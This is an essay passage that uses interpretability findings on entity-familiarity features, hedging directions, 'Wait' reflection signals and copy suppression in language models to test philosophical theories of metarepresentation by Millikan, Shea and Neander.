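*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", guessed pickleball. When a user asked the same thing in a chat, the model apologised and said it could find no definite record of a sports figure with that name. The paper traces the apology to a group of "can't answer" features that the chat format activates, so the model declines unless something suppresses them. A question about Michael Jordan activates features for Jordan, which activate "known answer" and "known entity" features. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball".

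The producer is the set of features that respond to Jordan's name, the signal is the activity of the known-answer features, and the consumer is the "can't answer" group. Boosting the known-answer features on the question about Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing the same features on the question about Jordan sometimes produced words such as "Underspecified". But boosting the features for unknown names didn't make the model refuse to answer about Jordan, and the interventions had interesting effects only when they were much stronger than the features' natural activity. The researchers take this as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism.

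The signal lets an answer through, whereas the abstention gate stops one. The signal succeeds when the answer is right. If training kept the circuit because the answers it let through were right, then on Millikan's theory the signal means that the answer will be right, and it means the same on Shea's theory if familiarity matters only because answers about familiar people tend to be right. On Neander's theory, the signal means that the name is familiar.

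One of the model's mistakes shows how these contents differ. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy did not write. Asked about the less well-known Josh Batson, it declined. Several known-answer features were weakly active in Karpathy's case, and suppressing them strongly enough produced a refusal. "This name is familiar" was true, and so was "the model has learned something about this person", since it connected Karpathy with deep learning, but "the answer will be right" was false. The researchers say that familiarity with the name led the model to guess wrongly that it could name a paper. Millikan could accept that description, but on Neander's theory the signal was correct and the mistake came later.

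### What the signal did before there were refusals

The Anthropic researchers built on *Do I Know This Entity?*, in which Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found similar signals in Google's Gemma 2 models. Ferrando's team used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They counted a player, film, song or city as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. One direction responded to unknown names of all four kinds, including "Michael Joordan" and the non-existent film "20 Angry Men".

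Adding this direction made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and removing it from the model's weights made the model refuse much less often. The added vector was about twice as long as the activation, so the signal may have less influence at its natural strength.

Ferrando and colleagues found the direction with autoencoders trained on the base model, before the chat training that encourages refusals. They suggest that chat training gave an existing mechanism a new use. They also found part of what the mechanism already did. Certain attention heads carry facts about a name to the end of the prompt, and adding the unknown-entity direction made those heads attend less to the name, even if the model had learned those facts well.

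This matters for the signal's content because it means the signal had a consumer before chat training. Attending to a name is useful only if there are stored facts about it to retrieve. On Millikan's theory, the signal in the base model would mean something like "there is nothing stored about this name". That content is about the model's memory, not about how obscure the person is or whether any answer is true. Chat training then added a consumer that succeeds when the answer would have been wrong. If this new use gave the signal a second content, one content can be true while the other is false, in a case like Karpathy's.

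### Knowing a name and knowing the answer

Familiarity depends on the model as well as the name, because one model's training data may include much more about a person than another's. The signal could depend on how much the model has learned about the person, or on whether what it has learned covers the question.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, compared four Polish models on 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. Probes separated the famous names from the invented ones almost perfectly in every model. But the models, from smallest to largest, answered correctly five times out of five for only 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the famous athletes. The grading was strict and marked some answers wrong because they had been cut short, but a more lenient standard still gave 6, 16, 24 and 33. The smallest model could therefore carry a nearly perfect signal of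 whether a name was famous while getting most of its answers about famous people wrong. Within the famous group, probes were much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

A familiar name can even cause the error. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The model strongly associates Obama with Chicago, which would have produced the right answer to a question about where he taught law. The name and how much the model has learned about Obama are the same in both cases, so neither can distinguish the error from the correct answer.

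To find errors of this kind, Cheang and colleagues stopped later positions from attending to the subject's name and measured how much the prediction changed. If it changed more than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as associated. Of the 12,293 answers from Meta's Llama-3-8B, 3,506 were correct, 1,406 were associated errors and 7,381 were unassociated errors. Standard detection methods scored 0.86 to 0.93 at separating unassociated errors from correct answers, where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.48 to 0.69 for associated errors. Refusal training had a similar limit. A model trained to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors, while still answering those it got right, refused 82 per cent of such questions. One trained on associated errors refused only 33 per cent.

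Cheang and colleagues conclude that these internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned, not whether the result is true. Recall is distinct from the subject's popularity, since 34 per cent of answers about the most popular subjects were still unassociated errors. Because recall is part of the model's own processing, a signal that tracks it is better evidence of self-monitoring than a signal that tracks the subject's obscurity would be. But the cue may be simple, since the middle-layer vectors for subjects of unassociated errors were about 5 per cent shorter than those for subjects of right answers. Such a cue resembles the clues in Proust's vehicle theory, in which the strength of a search helps to predict whether it will succeed.

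Shea's dopamine example suggests looking for a mismatch between two states instead. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) tested 12 measures of such a mismatch, including disagreement between the intermediate layers and the output, on structurally unanswerable questions and lists them among its negative results. This is slight evidence against the idea that a general internal conflict marks the questions a model should decline, though the conflict could take a form that none of the 12 captured.

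### Signals without refusals, and refusals without ignorance

The same kind of signal can have a consumer in one model and none in another. Brzezinka's four Polish models refused twice and hedged once in 2,520 answers about athletes. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) reports a similar split between models that often decline to answer about unfamiliar names and models that always produce a confident biography.

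In a second study, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) found that probes separated real names from invented ones in all four families of models tested. The largest Bielik, Qwen3 and PLLuM models never refused in 1,600 answers each, but Gemma-4-12B often did. On Neander's theory, the signal the probes detect could have the same content in all of these models. On Millikan's theory, it can't mean "this answer will be wrong" unless some part of the model withholds answers or otherwise guards against errors, though it may still guide how the model retrieves facts.

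Brzezinka then steered Gemma to make famous athletes look unfamiliar, which raised refusals from 24 to 100 per cent. Making obscure and invented athletes look familiar lowered refusals from 73 per cent to zero, and the model fluently invented biographies. A separate direction in a later layer, derived from refusals themselves, could reduce refusals but barely increase them. Gemma also refused 52 to 64 per cent of questions about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3 per cent of questions about cities. The consumer apparently responds to the kind of subject as well as its familiarity, which is a reason to separate what the signal describes from the command to refuse. Brzezinka cautions that the steering acted throughout the answer, and that showing the natural signal influences the decision needs further evidence.

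*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) shows why steering a model towards refusal may reveal only a command. Pushing the activations of Qwen3-1.7B towards refusal made most of its wrong answers begin like refusals, usually with "As", but only about a third of them went on to decline the question. Forcing the model to start with those words, without changing its activations, made it decline at the same rate. The steering direction seems to control how a reply opens. Pushing the other way turned most refusals into invented answers and left the right answers intact, so it didn't alter what the model had learned.

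This model refused 147 of 784 questions, all about events after its training data ended. Obscurity had little to do with the refusals. The model refused none of the 153 obscure older questions, though it got 102 of them wrong, including one about who won the Oscar for best actor in 1968. Nearly all the recent questions named a year, which may have been the cue. Refusing them was still sensible, since Kazei's counts imply that the model was wrong on 246 of the 341 recent questions it answered. Millikan could therefore say that a recent date is the cue and a wrong answer is the content. But the content "this happened after the training data ended" would explain equally well which questions the model refused. That content would be about the model's training, but whether it was correct would not depend on what any of the model's states represent.

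### Hedging

A model that hedges gives its answer but adds a warning. Ji and colleagues reported in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) that a single direction governs how much uncertainty a model expresses in words. Activation along this direction correlated only moderately with how much the model's answers varied in meaning when it was asked the same question repeatedly. Steering along the direction reduced confident false answers to short questions by about 30 per cent.

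The producer is whatever raises activation along this direction, and the consumer is the later part of the network that selects words such as "probably". A hedge is useful when the answer is wrong because it makes the reader less likely to rely on that answer, so Millikan's method can again give the content "this answer is wrong". But the hedge need not change the answer. The reply "it was probably Lyon" still gives Lyon, and the hedge corrects the reader's trust in the answer instead of the state that produced it.

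The signal could also have begun as a representation of someone else's uncertainty. Ferrando and colleagues found a direction that separated questions Gemma would get wrong from ones it would get right, with a score of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same direction was active where information was missing or undisclosed, such as in a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. We would expect this if pre-training produced a signal about what a text leaves unknown and the chat model reused it for its own answers. On Neander's theory, the signal might mean "undisclosed" in both settings. On Millikan's, it would mean that the model's answer is wrong only if some later part of the model uses it in a way that succeeds because the answer is wrong. A correlation with errors doesn't establish that such a use exists.

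In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026), Li, Bai and colleagues describe six directions as "functional metacognitive states", including self-assessed ability, perceived risk, computational effort and the expertise of the audience. To find the direction for ability, they told the model before each question either that it was an experienced mathematical expert or that it was a small model that often made mistakes. A probe trained to tell the two versions apart did so almost perfectly in the larger Qwen models.

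The versions differ in their prompts, so a probe could succeed by detecting the wording. Li and colleagues argue against this kind of shortcut by showing that the probes also work on a new set of factual questions. But they put the same framing sentences before the new questions, so the probes don't depend on the original questions but could still be detecting the framing. In the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe for effort was already perfect at the first layer, where one would expect information about the words rather than a considered judgement of the task.

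Steering along the ability direction raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on school mathematics from 25 to 44 per cent, although 25 per cent is oddly low for a model of that size, so it is hard to say what improved. Steering along the effort direction made the 30-billion-parameter model's answers 28 per cent shorter and slightly more accurate. Some later part of the network evidently uses these directions. But the producer gets its information from the prompt's description of the model, and whether "you are an expert" is true doesn't depend on the answer the model is preparing. The audience direction was easy to decode but had almost no effect when steered alone, and Li and colleagues call it encoded but unused. If it is unused, a consumer theory would give it no content, though steering more strongly or at a different layer might still reveal a use.

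### Saying "wait"

Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer, and often interrupt it with "Wait". Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) note in *Metacognition in LLMs* that researchers often call such reflection and revision "metacognition", although it fits the term's psychological meaning only loosely. The question here is whether the signal before "Wait" registers a mistake.

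*From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compares activations just before "Wait" with activations at the same tokens, such as full stops, where no reflection followed. The difference between the two averages served as a steering vector. Adding it increased reflection and raised accuracy by up to 12 per cent. Subtracting it shortened the output by more than 32 per cent without a significant loss of accuracy, which suggests that many of the reflections weren't correcting anything.

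In one example, the model divided 3 by 0 while converting the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates, then caught the problem, writing "Wait" and noting that the result was undefined. After finding the right angle, it wrote "Wait" again and checked the angle against the point's position. A vector averaged over both kinds of occasion could represent an error, or merely the start of more working.

Du, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior*, traced the stages before a model writes "Wait". They decoded each layer's activations as though it were the last layer. In a 28-layer model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a direction in layers 8 to 15 corresponded to words such as "detailed" or "concise". In layers 16 to 21, either turning words such as "but" or concluding words such as "so" became likely, and "Wait" became likely only in layers 22 to 27. Both asking for more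 detail and steering moved the early activations along the direction and changed the balance of words in the later stages.

The work of Du and colleagues identifies a producer, a signal and a consumer, but the signal looks like an instruction about how long to think. They derived it by comparing prompts that asked for detailed reasoning with prompts that asked for concise reasoning, and that comparison could not have isolated a signal that separates mistakes from correct steps. Their two models wrote "Wait" 535 and 1,553 times on 200 school mathematics problems, or about three and eight times per problem. Models like these usually solve such problems, so most uses of "Wait" probably didn't follow a mistake.

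As with the abstention gate, the signal can mean "there is an error above" despite frequent false alarms, but Shea's input condition still requires it to occur more often after errors than after correct steps. Researchers could test this by comparing how often "Wait" follows wrong steps and right steps of similar difficulty. Even if the signal passed, it would be about steps already written, and the revision would add new words without changing the state that produced the old ones.

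### Cancelling an earlier prediction

Some parts of a language model change an earlier prediction before it reaches the output. *Copy Suppression* (2023), by Callum McDougall and colleagues, describes an attention head that does this in GPT-2 Small, a very small early model from OpenAI. Models tend to repeat words that are already in the text, so after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers may raise the probability of "love". When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that word and lowers its probability. This makes "war" more probable than "love". The paper reports that this behaviour explained 77 per cent of the head's effect, and that suppressing naive copying made the model's predictions better calibrated.

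Copy suppression also helps explain self-repair, in which a network compensates when researchers disable one of its parts. If they disable the part that promotes "love", the head has nothing to suppress, so the output changes less than expected. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39 per cent of self-repair in one narrow task to this. Rushing and Nanda found in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) that the compensation occurs in several families of models but is incomplete and varies greatly between prompts. Some of it comes from the step that rescales the final vector, which strengthens the remaining contributions when one is missing.

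The Anthropic researchers noticed related features in the late layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku. One was active when "Austin" was the likely next word and made "Austin" less likely. Another did the same for "rabbit" but made the fragments "ra" and "bit" more likely, so it may concern how the word is split into tokens. The researchers suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence but are unsure of their exact role.

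Copy suppression fits Shea's account of prediction errors well. The head is the producer, the amount by which it lowers "love" is the signal, and the final step, which adds this amount to the other contributions, is the consumer. Suppose the earlier layers give "love" a probability of 40 per cent in contexts where it comes next 10 per cent of the time. The correct adjustment is a reduction of 30 percentage points. If they had given it 10 per cent for the same text, the correct adjustment would have been zero. So whether the signal is correct depends on what the earlier state represents, as it does with dopamine.

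The rival first-order content is that "love" is unlikely to come next. That would be just as true if the earlier layers had not predicted "love", but the head would then rightly do nothing, because there would be no prediction to lower. The head is useful only when the earlier prediction is too high. The metarepresentational content also explains why heads like this favour wrong answers in certain tasks, which researchers had already noticed. After "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the right next word is "Mary", which has already appeared in the sentence. On the metarepresentational reading, a head that lowers "Mary" misrepresents a good prediction as too high.

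### Whether Shea's criterion lets in too much

It may seem absurd that one attention head in a tiny model has a metarepresentation, and the worry grows when we consider how many other parts might qualify. A formula might predict a house's price by starting with 300,000 for its size and subtracting 20,000 for its age. If the size term had been lower for old houses, the right subtraction would have been smaller. The correct value of the age term therefore seems to depend on the size term, yet the age term registers only that the house is old. Every layer of a transformer similarly adds to a running total, and training adjusts all the layers together. If this kind of dependence were enough for metarepresentation, nearly every late layer would contain metarepresentations.

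Unlike the house formula's age term, copy suppression depends on the earlier state on each occasion. If we remove the prediction of "love" for a single sentence, the suppression disappears, whereas the formula still subtracts 20,000 for a house's age when we change only its size term. We can therefore add the requirement behind the test with "Lyon" and "Dijon", that a signal respond to the earlier state's content on each occasion. The dopamine signal meets this requirement, but the age term doesn't. The rescaling step also responds to earlier states on each occasion, but only to the length of the vector, so it is more like a remark about a map's yellow paper.

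The table applies this requirement to the four mechanisms. The second column corresponds to the content according to Neander's theory, and the third to the content according to Millikan's and usually Shea's.

| Signal | What the producer responds to | When the response succeeds | Changes with the earlier state while the text stays fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-answer features | A familiar name | The answer is right | Unknown |
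| Hedging direction | Unclear | The answer is wrong and the reader needs warning | Unknown |
| Direction before "Wait" | Requests for longer working, among other things | More working repairs a mistake | Unknown |
| Copy suppression | A word that is both predicted and already in the text | The prediction was too high | Yes |

With the added requirement, Shea's theory seems to count copy suppression as a metarepresentation. This seems to be no reason to reject the theory, since Shea already counts simple signals in rats as metarepresentations. Someone who shares Ramsey's doubts can still say that "the head lowers words that are predicted and already present" explains everything the head does. The sentence about Mary and John partly answers this, because the description covers the head's behaviour there but doesn't explain why that behaviour counts as a mistake. But if such a simple mechanism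 qualifies, finding a metarepresentation in a language model is no evidence that the model has anything like a person's awareness of what they know.

Refusal looks more like self-knowledge than copy suppression does, but the case that it corrects an earlier state is weaker, because the familiarity signal appears at the person's name, probably before the model has settled on an answer. In Karpathy's case, researchers could replace the title the model has prepared with the title of a paper he did write, keep the question the same, and see whether the known-answer features become more active. If they don't, the features are responding to Karpathy rather than to the answer.
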